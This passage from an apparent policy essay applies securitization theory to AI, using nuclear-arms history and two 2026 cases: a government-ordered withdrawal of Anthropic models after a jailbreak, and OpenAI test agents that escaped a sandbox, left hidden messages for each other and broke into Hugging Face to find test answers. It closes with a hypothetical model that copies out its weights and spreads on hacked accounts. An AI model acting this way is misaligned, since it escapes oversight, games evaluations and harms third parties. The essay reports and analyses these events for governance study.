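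The idea of a test ban predated the crisis. Negotiators had been working on one since 1958, and the public had worried about radioactive fallout since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The crisis gave two leaders a strong personal reason to finish the work.

Kennedy also had to win support at home. The American military chiefs accepted the treaty on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The Soviet Union, which had backed down when it was the far weaker nuclear power, set out to catch up, and its arsenal grew from roughly 3,000 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

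So the same fright made accidental war less likely but made the arms race worse. After an AI incident, the United States and China could similarly agree to warn each other about escaped systems while both spending more to build stronger ones.

### Agreeing too late

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* explains why rivals may recognize a danger only when it has become very hard to remove. It starts from the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. When a technology is new, a government can control it fairly easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, armies and voters depend on the technology.

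Nuclear weapons followed this pattern. In the 1940s people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity. By the time most governments accepted that it might, the great powers had built their defence plans around it. Lewis-Jones adds a psychological reason, that nuclear-armed states come to see the weapons as part of their identity, so disarming threatens it.

The article also argues that nuclear weapons replaced a frequent danger with a rarer and much larger one. Many people believe that the bomb has prevented wars between great powers. If deterrence rarely fails, each generation of leaders can enjoy its benefits and will probably be gone before it fails. For illustration, if the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, a president who serves eight years faces a chance of about 8 percent, and the chance over a century is about 63 percent. Surveys in the 1980s found that people who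 thought a nuclear war might well kill them rarely named it among the country's biggest problems. It seemed distant, and they did not think they could do anything about it.

In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov use the cases of nuclear weapons and climate change to argue that policymakers in a system of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats, meaning that they come to treat the danger as a permanent part of life. This takes away the urgency that a securitizing move needs.

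This account fits some parts of AI better than others. People disagree about the danger now, as they did in the 1940s, and AI is becoming entrenched faster than the bomb did. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is already an important commercial technology, mostly in private hands, while the economic value of nuclear energy was unclear at first. A company that releases a slightly more capable model also profits at once, and each release may carry only a small risk.

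Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as anyone keeps them, but many researchers think the danger from superintelligence is concentrated in the period when people first build it, after which they will either have it under control or not. If they are right, there would be no quiet decades in which to get used to the risk. Defenders of the lock-in account can reply that making AI safe could take a long time, and that a solution might not last.

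Superintelligence also doesn't exist yet, so no army depends on it and no government would have to dismantle it. A ban on building it could still allow today's chatbots. But the history of the atomic bomb suggests that this advantage may not be enough. In 1946 the American stockpile was still tiny, so dependence on the bomb was hardly the obstacle to controlling it. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach an agreement because they didn't trust each other and disagreed about how serious the danger was.

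### Who would be speaking for humanity

Even a successful agreement could harm some people. Hobson and Corry warn that appeals to the security of humanity could let powerful states pursue their own interests in everyone's name. They expect a "global security elite" working within existing hierarchies to decide what counts as a threat to humanity and what people must give up to avoid it.

Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is fairly direct, so the emergency it creates might end, whereas risks are endless because almost any activity could contribute to a future disaster. They illustrate where this leads with the "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which Bostrom considers whether a civilization that kept discovering dangerous technologies would need to monitor everyone. Applied to AI, the same reasoning could extend inspections from a few huge data centres to every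 powerful computer.

The nuclear cases partly support this warning. Baruch presented his plan as one for humanity, but under it the United States would have been the last to disarm. The Nonproliferation Treaty still allows only some states to have nuclear weapons. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to license superintelligence only for themselves would repeat this inequality. Sears took the criticism seriously. Belfield recalls him describing his own work in a 2020 conversation as "guilty of papering-over difference".

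However, countries without frontier AI could lose more from an uncontrolled system than from an unequal treaty that prevented one. Hobson and Corry's warning is a better argument for giving those countries a say in the rules than for having no rules.

### The conditions in late 2026

In late 2026, the distribution of power was probably the least favourable of Sears's conditions. In a Chinese essay on AI governance published in September, Zhou Li wrote that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models was still narrowing. Zhou's evidence included Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came fourth among 189 in one ranking in July. When a lead is shrinking, the leader has a reason to hurry, and the follower has a reason to refuse a freeze because it is catching up.

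Parity might eventually calm rival AI powers, as nuclear parity calmed the United States and the Soviet Union around 1970. But a country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which extra AI capability stops being strategically useful. Two equal AI powers might therefore keep racing.

Domestic actors were divided in both countries. American companies had invoked China to ask for lighter rules, while many researchers, including some at those companies, had warned of extinction. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, few of them would press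 Beijing to restrain superintelligence.

The Chinese state had started to discuss the danger more openly. Thorbecke notes that an official safety framework warned that AI development may become self-accelerating. On 16 November, *Qiushi* published its essay on AI governance. Besides the passage on human survival, the essay said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that no single country could handle dangers that cross borders so easily.

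This comes close to humanity securitization, with AI as the named threat. But the survival warning is a short passage in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on waterworks and power grids, autonomous weapons and global inequality. A follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website proposed modest remedies. It called for keeping AI under human control and setting red lines, but suggested that countries start with uncontroversial subjects such as disease monitoring and disaster relief. The essay is closer to riskification than to securitization because it proposes no extraordinary measures.

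*Qiushi* also accused unnamed countries of treating too much of AI as a security matter, citing repeated export controls. It complained that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large models and that poorer ones have little say in the rules. The complaint is partly self-interested, since China wants the restricted chips, but it is also close to what Hobson and Corry fear. It fits Beijing's suspicion that calls to slow AI are meant to hold China back.

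Leaders' beliefs had changed the most. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he and Donald Trump agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold regular talks called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz expected to meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the talks as covering the technology's benefits as well as its risks, so the two leaders had not named it simply as a threat.

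They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI that day while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The next day, though, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024, more narrowly, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

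The Shenzhen meeting may show less agreement than it appears to. China's own record of it is short and adds little. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the two leaders did not go into what superintelligence means, and the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before they met. Trump seems to have believed that two presidents could make a deal about AI but that an international body should not regulate it. That would rule out anything like the authority Baruch proposed but leave room for something like the hotline.

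### What an incident could change

An AI incident would probably affect leaders' beliefs first, and the effect would depend heavily on what they learned from it. Hiroshima showed what the bomb could do for the country that had it, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that the Soviet project accelerated afterwards. In the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, by contrast, a nuclear technology harmed the country that owned it. Soviet officials admitted the accident only after Swedish workers had detected the fallout. Five months after the accident, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents quickly. Gorbachev later wrote that Chernobyl had helped him imagine what a nuclear bomb would do.

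A successful AI cyberattack would resemble Hiroshima in that officials in the other country would see a weapon they lacked. An AI system that escaped from its developers and damaged their country would be more like Chernobyl, and would give both governments a better reason to name AI as the threat. Even then, each might conclude that the other was careless. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website accepted that loss of control was a real risk and presented the case as proof that American policy paid too little attention to safety.

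American officials could do the same in reverse. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so a criminal anywhere could use one. If a terrorist attacked an American city with a modified Chinese model, Washington could blame the terrorist, the practice of publishing weights, or China. An accident that harmed both countries at once would be harder for either to blame on the other, though the dispute over the origin of Covid-19 shows it can be done.

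An incident would bring new people into the domestic debate and discredit others. The sheep killed in Utah and the Japanese fishermen exposed to fallout gave critics of weapons tests concrete cases that officials could not dismiss as theory. An AI accident could do the same for researchers who warn about loss of control, especially if a company had ignored its own staff. If the victims were soldiers or the attacker was foreign, frightened leaders would call military officials first.

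A single incident would change the distribution of power least, but it could still change what each side believes about that distribution. If the United States withdrew its best models after an accident, Chinese leaders might see a chance to overtake it, and American leaders would know this when deciding how long to keep the models offline. Both governments would have to stop at about the same time, and each would need some proof that the other had stopped.

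The incident channel could help with this if officials used it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A government that is embarrassed by an accident, or is still finding out what happened, has reasons not to answer. Thorbecke wants companies and researchers in the two countries to have direct channels too, which might keep working when the official one did not.

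The rivals would also have to put an agreement in writing before their fear faded or their leaders changed. Kennedy was assassinated three months after the test ban treaty, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him the following year, but the treaty and the hotline lasted. They were possible so soon after the crisis partly because diplomats had already spent years on the details of a test ban. By November 2026, Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and to set up a channel for incidents, but they had not agreed to limit how capable an AI system either country could build.

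## Two cases worked through: the model withdrawal of June 2026 and the sandbox breakout of July 2026

Most of the evidence about how governments would react to an AI alarm comes from exercises and other technologies. In the summer of 2026, the American government faced two real alarms less than six weeks apart. In June, officials feared what foreigners might do with two new Anthropic models, and the company took both offline. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. The government took drastic action in June but not in July, even though only the July event involved an attack.

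### A senator's account of the NSA's tests

In April, Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, one of them 27 years old. American intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic to test the model.

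Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, briefly mentioned the results at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. The NSA declined to comment, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). According to Capacity, an official gave the Associated Press a milder account, saying that Mythos had identified some vulnerabilities within hours but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time.

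Finding a flaw is very different from breaking in, but outsiders cannot tell which account is right because the systems are classified. Both describe a test the agencies had agreed to.

Warner's remark was at most half of a securitizing move. He named a danger to the state's secrets but, in the reported words, did not ask for any extraordinary measure. *The Economist* published the claim on 14 June, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* says that the report initially drew little attention. Warner had also criticized the Pentagon over its dispute with Anthropic, accusing the Defense Department in February of trying to "bully" the company (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic* (2026)). The government restricted Anthropic's models the day after the hearing, but officials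 gave reasons other than Warner's remark.

### An order that ruled out compulsory licences

President Trump had already set a policy for such models on 2 June, when he signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order deals mainly with cyber security. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes the worry as AI that can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run complex operations with little human help.

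Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps select. Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. He added that nothing in the section on frontier models authorized a compulsory licence for developing or releasing them.

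The order is written in the language of national securitization. It names "adversaries" as a threat, and one of its goals is "our global AI dominance". But Trump reached it through fairly ordinary politics. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting top AI executives to the signing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR Group, 2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that the May draft allowed the government 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14. This kind of compromise is typical of a politicized issue.

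A Paris School scholar would pay more attention to the classified test. Trump let the NSA, a security agency, decide which models mattered and therefore who fell under the policy, and he did so without declaring an emergency.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon soon found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Rasser notes reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

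At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

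Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He was the securitizing actor, the American state was the referent object, and foreign intelligence services were the named threat. He treated the models much like the government treats advanced chips, which it considers valuable equipment that an enemy must not get. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones.

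Other officials blamed Anthropic. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to their concerns had brought on the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the executive order. A source close to the company replied that the government had given no details in its first call and had only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

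The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Administration officials said it gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen Fable find only a few minor, already known flaws. It later reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. More than 100 cybersecurity experts signed a letter saying the Mythos models were good at such work but "not uniquely good".

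Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the experts wanted to keep using the models. But the government did not publish the evidence that could have rebutted their claims. If Anthropic and the experts were right, foreign intelligence services could have found the same flaws with tools they already had, and the United States gained little from the withdrawal.

### Who had to accept the claim

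Lutnick needed very few people to agree. He used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that there had been no interagency review. Kessler said the decision followed an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

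The enabling audience was therefore a small group of officials, mainly in the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House. The public learned of the order from Anthropic's announcement, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

On 18 June, after the decision, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions about the reasons for it. They asked which laws he was relying on, what evidence showed a risk of foreign military use, whether other models had the same abilities and who could decide to restore access. The Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) shows that these members, who follow AI closely, did not know how the decision had been made or what would reverse it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in July that the administration was increasingly making policy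 through private letters to individual companies.

Lutnick needed only one company to comply, whereas Liberia's Ebola quarantine depended on the cooperation of tens of thousands of residents. Anthropic obeyed within hours, though it publicly disagreed. Because so few companies build frontier AI, a government can restrict it without persuading many people.

It is harder to show that the other officials believed survival was at stake. Officials who spoke to reporters agreed that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough, but they could have thought this without believing the country was in serious danger.

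### Extraordinary measure or routine law

The letter was arguably routine, since Congress had passed the law behind it in 2018 and nobody declared an emergency. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the view that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* adds that the Commerce Department had been signalling for five years that it thought export controls could cover advanced AI.

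The case against depends on the definition of an export. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user only sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the model's weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. The department has treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules do not cover.

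Officials could reply that foreigners can copy a model without seeing its weights, through a technique called *distillation*. They ask the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, given how the rules treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

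The regulation Lutnick cited also deals with military intelligence users from listed countries, but he applied it to every foreign national. A Biden administration rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items might have given him a stronger legal basis, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used this power over emerging technologies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the extension of controls to models and access to them "unprecedented". The four House members asked whether Lutnick had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the law required. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

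Lutnick's action is best described as an extraordinary use of a routine tool. Ten days earlier, the administration had described what ordinary politics would accept when Trump publicly disclaimed any compulsory licence for releasing new models. The disclaimer covered only part of Trump's own order, so Lutnick did not violate it when he imposed a licence requirement on one company in a confidential letter. But this was a bigger departure from normal policy than the chip controls of 2022, which applied a familiar kind of restriction to physical goods going to a rival.

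### The terms of the return

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter that day, he reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

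Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter the company had trained in the meantime, which blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, but the government had more influence over Anthropic's releases after the dispute than before it.

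For a few days, government-approved organizations could use the more dangerous model while the public could use neither model. Elbe had feared that treating AIDS as a security issue would similarly put elites first.

OpenAI limited a release without receiving such a letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had asked it to restrict the launch. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary framework, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

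The controls had little direct effect on the pace of AI development. They interrupted sales for 18 days, and Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the two models, which may have slowed some research. But Lutnick did not tell the company to stop training new models.

### What happened in July

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

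OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had left off the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' maximum capability. The models were supposed to work in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, without open access to the internet. They got out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them.

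OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a fuller account. A research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible. Many copies of it were working on separate tasks and were not supposed to communicate, but they found a way to leave each other messages and began to share discoveries and divide up the work. Some copies objected and refused to take part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but the cheating did not improve their scores.

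Whether this was a loss of control depends on the second half of the definition. The agents certainly acted against their operators' intentions. OpenAI was able to stop them once it understood what they were doing, but it took far too long to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders responsible for security did not realize what this meant. The alert that led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public. OpenAI calculated that its existing monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face.

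### Who named the AI as the threat

OpenAI called the sandbox breakout a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and said that AI agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This comes close to humanity securitization, because OpenAI named the danger itself as the threat. The referent object was vaguer, since OpenAI wrote about meaningful human control over AI and about harm to other companies' systems but did not say that humanity's survival was at stake. It also did not ask for emergency powers. It promised better monitoring, stricter isolation and more training to make its models stop when a task is impossible, all of which belong to riskification.

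OpenAI also repeated its argument for giving defenders advanced models early. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and asked for "broad access to AI for every defender". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* adds that the proposals included $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. The company responsible and its victim disagreed about secrecy but agreed that defenders needed more AI, much as officials had in RAND's exercises.

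It would have been difficult to blame a rival state, because an American company's AI had attacked another American company. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face, the company attacked, used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to detect and respond to the breach.

Most of the secrecy in this case came from OpenAI. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that in the first days after OpenAI's announcement, neither company gave the exact date of the attack, and OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI published a full technical report five weeks after the announcement. Two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own findings the same day. Anthropic had reviewed the evidence about Fable with the government, Amazon and other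 partners, but no independent investigators published a comparable report.

### The official response

The known response from Washington was mild. Trump's chief technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cyber security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask for a briefing. The two lawmakers criticized OpenAI for apparently failing to detect the attack as it happened. But they also worried that safeguards could stop defenders from using AI models, and wrote that safety, security and innovation "must coexist" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

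By autumn, members of Congress had proposed stronger measures. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow or halt frontier models. Senator John Kennedy introduced a different bill that would leave the kill switch in private hands, and the Senate blocked it in September. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, which would put the Commerce Department in charge, argued that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Kristoffersen (2026) cautions that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for thinking about hard policy choices.

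The breakout probably helped these bills, but June's events gave legislators separate reasons to want clearer rules. The bills are at most securitizing moves so far, because Congress has not accepted them.

OpenAI did more to slow AI development than the government did. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. The company had moved staff to security and safety work, and reported significant costs and delays to its research. The measures were voluntary, and OpenAI could decide when to resume.

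### Comparing the two

| | Withdrawal, June | Breakout, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | The Commerce Secretary | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Referent object | The American state | Unclear; human control of AI and other companies' systems |
| Named threat | Foreign military intelligence services | The models' own behaviour |
| Audience | A few officials | The AI industry, the public and Congress |
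| Measures | A compulsory licence | The company's own pause and safeguards; a request for a briefing |
| Secrecy | Confidential letter; evidence never published | Few details at first, then a full report |
| Effect on pace | Two models offline for 18 days; no limit on training | Some training paused; largest run on hold in late August |

The table seems to show the government acting when somebody names a rival and waiting when somebody names the AI, but other differences between the cases could explain the contrast. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February. Rasser writes that an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, although his own argument does not depend on it. Fable was also on sale to the public, so officials thought they had a danger to prevent, whereas OpenAI had stopped its test and locked away the research model by the time officials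 had to respond. Anthropic also disputed the government's concerns, while OpenAI admitted fault.

The most convincing explanation is that officials had a familiar legal power to use in June but not in July. Export law exists to keep technology away from foreigners, so a minister who describes a danger as foreign can act in an afternoon, even on doubtful legal grounds. No equally familiar power covered an American company's internal experiment. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise similarly had well-known options against China but few against a rogue AI.

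June's measures would not have prevented July's accident either, because officials in June were worried about who might use a model, and no user was involved in the accident. Trump's order lets the government test a model before its developer releases it to trusted partners, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack. A licence for foreign users would not have stopped the attack, since the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers.

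The June case supports part of the prediction that security politics tightens state control of AI. Officials gained earlier access to models and more say over who could use them, and they made the decision secretly. The case does not show that this control speeds up development, but it does show that national securitization can temporarily take AI away from the public, which could easily look like containment of the technology. The July case is a better test of containment because people named the AI's own behaviour as the threat. A company slowed down, but the government did not treat the model as it treats a dangerous pathogen.

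### Into the autumn

Trump had given his officials 60 days, until the start of August, to design the voluntary testing framework. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell how the government was testing the most capable models or what would happen to a model that worried officials.

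Some of this secrecy is defensible, because attackers might learn from the NSA's cyber tests if they were published, and companies could train their models to pass them. But this is a weak reason to hide the procedure, including how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it. The House members had asked for much the same information about Fable in June. The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the framework is still voluntary, because a company that privately agrees to delay a model may be acting freely or may be afraid of another letter.

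Neither event led to a lasting restriction on how capable a public model could be. The limits on GPT-5.6 were temporary, and companies kept releasing stronger models. OpenAI had expected that its Astra models might have "cyber-critical capabilities", and by the end of November it had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same month.

*When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, September 2026) argued that people had come to view advanced AI as a strategic national asset instead of commercial software, and called for independent oversight. That view fits the government's conduct in June. Officials wanted Mythos kept from foreigners and available to American defenders, so they had little reason to want it gone.

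### Without deaths or panic

Neither event tests how governments would respond to a disaster that killed many people. The danger in June was what foreign intelligence services might do later, and for most people the withdrawal meant that a product stopped working for 18 days. The July attack exposed a limited amount of private data and created a great deal of work for two companies.

Officials therefore had time to negotiate with Anthropic almost daily and to wait weeks for OpenAI's report. Nobody had died, and no crowds were demanding punishment. OpenAI also admitted that its models were responsible, which settled the question of blame within days. After a disaster, a company facing enormous damages claims might deny responsibility, and a government might have to name a threat before investigators had finished.

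If the July agents had shut down a hospital and patients had died, the public might have accepted AI as the threat, and the kill-switch bills might have passed. But frightened officials might also have been more willing to act on a suspicion about China before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. The mild response in July is poor evidence about either possibility, because officials were not under that kind of pressure.

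The June case is slightly more informative, because officials could hardly have moved much faster in a disaster. According to Rasser, about 24 hours passed between the first reports of Amazon's findings and Lutnick's letter. A few officials took two leading AI models offline worldwide without needing a vote or a court order, although nobody had been hurt.

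## Whether security politics over AI could be justified, and how it could end

When American officials forced two AI models offline in June 2026, critics asked whether the law allowed it. Scholars of securitization would also ask whether emergency methods are ever morally right, and they disagree about the answer.

Ole Wæver generally prefers desecuritization. Baele and Thomson point out that his first paper on the subject, in 1989, gave desecuritization more attention than securitization. Floyd's *Symposium introduction*, part of a set of essays about her own theory, quotes his list of the "inevitable negative effects" of any securitization: leaders argue from necessity and consider fewer options, and a smaller elite gains power. If he is right, these effects occur even when the danger is real and a country's leaders are honest.

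Claudia Aradau goes further and considers securitization inherently negative. In *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, Roe summarizes her case as two objections: security politics makes fast-track decisions normal, and it turns some people into enemies.

Paul Roe and Rita Floyd both doubt the first charge. They think a democratic government facing an emergency usually asks the legislature for new powers rather than simply ignoring it. The United States did both in October 2001, when Congress passed the Patriot Act in public while the NSA's new surveillance stayed secret. So emergencies don't always require secrecy. But only one senator voted against the act, which suggests a frightened legislature may not be much of a check.

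Roe answers the second charge by arguing that security policy can have three different aims. A town facing burglaries by bored young people can arrest the burglars, fit alarms, or open a youth centre. He calls these elimination, management and transformation, and only elimination needs an enemy. After an AI incident, a government could similarly hunt down the system responsible, protect the power grid from the next one, or relieve the competitive pressure that led companies to neglect safety.

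### Floyd's tests

Floyd accepts that securitization does harm but thinks it is sometimes justified, as war can be. Her theory of just securitization adapts the tradition of just war. By securitization she means measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence involved. A government may start using them only if it meets five criteria:

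1. There is a real threat to the survival or essential character of the referent object.
2. The referent object deserves protection. People always do, while states, ecosystems and other species qualify only if they serve human needs.
3. Those who declare the emergency sincerely intend to protect that referent object.
4. They expect the measures to do more good than harm, counting only the good of removing this threat.
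5. The measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

Three more criteria apply once an emergency has begun. The measures must address only the threat, do as little harm as possible while still working, and respect certain human rights.

Floyd wanted the theory to make securitization rarer, and admitted in her 2019 book that perhaps no real case would meet its criteria. She later argued that the millions of deaths from Covid-19 and the success of lockdowns had weakened the view that desecuritization is always morally better.

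The theory has no criterion for audience consent or for who has the authority to act. The criminologist Ian Loader found the lack of an audience requirement surprising. Floyd left out authority because groups other than governments can securitize too, and she thinks the second and third criteria already guard against selfish uses.

### An escaped model

Suppose a company uses thousands of copies of an unreleased AI model for its own research. On a Monday, engineers discover that some copies have sent the model's weights to rented servers in four countries. When a hosting company shuts down one server, the model starts up on others, which it pays for from hacked business accounts. By Thursday, the intrusions have knocked out an ambulance dispatch centre, three people have died, and nobody knows what the model is trying to do.

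The prime minister proposes an emergency order. Police would not need a court's approval to disconnect a data centre they suspected of running a copy, and every company in the country would have to stop training frontier models for 90 days.

Three deaths don't threaten the survival of a country, so the first criterion depends on what the model could do next. Floyd asks whether the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe in the threat, which doesn't require certainty. The engineers have good evidence of a loss of control, but much less evidence that anyone's way of life is in danger. Tests from before the escape showing that the model could shut down a well-defended power grid would help the prime minister's case more than another day of disruption would.

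The second criterion is easy to meet if the prime minister wants to protect people, but it would be much harder to meet if the order were meant to protect the country's lead in AI.

Sincerity is harder to judge, but the exemptions would offer some evidence. If the defence ministry could go on training its own models during the 90 days, or kept a captured copy to use as a weapon, people would have reason to doubt that the prime minister believed such models were too dangerous to build.

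When judging proportionality, the government could not count side benefits such as slower job losses, but it would have to count harmful side effects. Hospitals and banks also run software in data centres, so a careless disconnection could easily kill more than three people.

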